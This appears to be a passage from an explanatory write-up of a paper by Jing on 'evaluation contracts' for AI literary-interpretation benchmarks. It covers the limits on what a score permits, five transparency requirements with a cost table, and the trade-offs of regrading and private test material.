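Jing calls the conditions behind a score its *evaluation contract*: the materials, the task, the scoring criteria, the inferences that the result permits and what counts as failure. The contract for the *Gatsby* essay covers one essay, one edition and three judges. It permits the conclusion that most of the essay's interpretations have support, but not that the model understands Fitzgerald, or even that its interpretations of novels are 78% reliable.

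Jing calls it *standing substitution* when someone uses a real pass as the main reason for a stronger claim, adds no new evidence or argument, and drops the original limits. A simple test is to put the limits back. If the headline became "14 of 18 interpretations in one essay on *The Great Gatsby* had support", readers would be unlikely to take it as proof that the model understands Fitzgerald.

Jing's example counts most against evaluations that check only facts and citations. A judge who searched for contrary evidence before grading the interpretation should have found the letters. But a judge can search only the available material, and a new document may turn up later. So Jing lets people build on an established interpretation but treats it as unproven and open to revision.

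### Jing's five requirements and their cost

Jing proposes five public requirements to keep interpretations open in this way. The paper doesn't test them or measure what it takes to meet them, so the last column is an estimate.

| Requirement | For the *Gatsby* essay | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the materials, their versions and who can access them | name the edition and the criticism consulted, and what the evaluator excluded | low, unless the material is private |
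| Keep facts, model output and the researcher's interpretation separate | add a column to the table of claims | low |
| Make failure, downgrading and withdrawal take effect | change the grade and correct the pages that repeat it | continues after publication |
| Keep dated versions of the evaluation contract | record each change to the labels | high if old results need regrading |
| Say who judges, explains and can withdraw the result | name the judges and someone who handles corrections | low to write down, but that person needs time and authority |

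In the strike example, a list of materials could reveal that nobody had consulted the union's archive. Separating the kinds of claim would show that the lack of leaders was a historian's judgment, not a recorded fact. The other requirements would help once somebody produced the letters, because there would be a person to tell and a way to change the conclusion. But none of the five obliges anyone to look for counterevidence, so a team could meet them all and still miss the letters. Jing accepts that the requirements can't guarantee a true interpretation.

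Naming a responsible person doesn't prevent errors either. Rosenbaum's name was on the cover of *The Future of Truth*, and the false quotations still reached print, but there was someone to answer for them afterwards.

Changing the labels could require the most work. At the VARIERR annotators' pace of roughly five minutes per item, a judge would need about an hour and a half for the 18 interpretations in the *Gatsby* essay. If a project had graded 500 such essays and then changed its definition of "weak", regrading all 9,000 interpretations would take each judge about 750 hours. Jing allows the project to keep the old results instead and state which of them are still comparable with the new ones, which would take less time.

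Jing also warns that a team can make withdrawal so cumbersome that nobody uses it, and says the requirements should match the risk. For a student's question about a poem, naming the edition and separating quotation from interpretation is probably enough. A published commentary or legal brief justifies all the requirements, since other people will rely on it.

Openness can also conflict with good testing. For example, publishing the private short stories that Subbiah and colleagues used would let future models train on them. When material has to stay private, Jing recommends saying so and making a weaker claim. An evaluator could report that a model interpreted a set of private stories well, but should add that outsiders can't check the grades against the stories.
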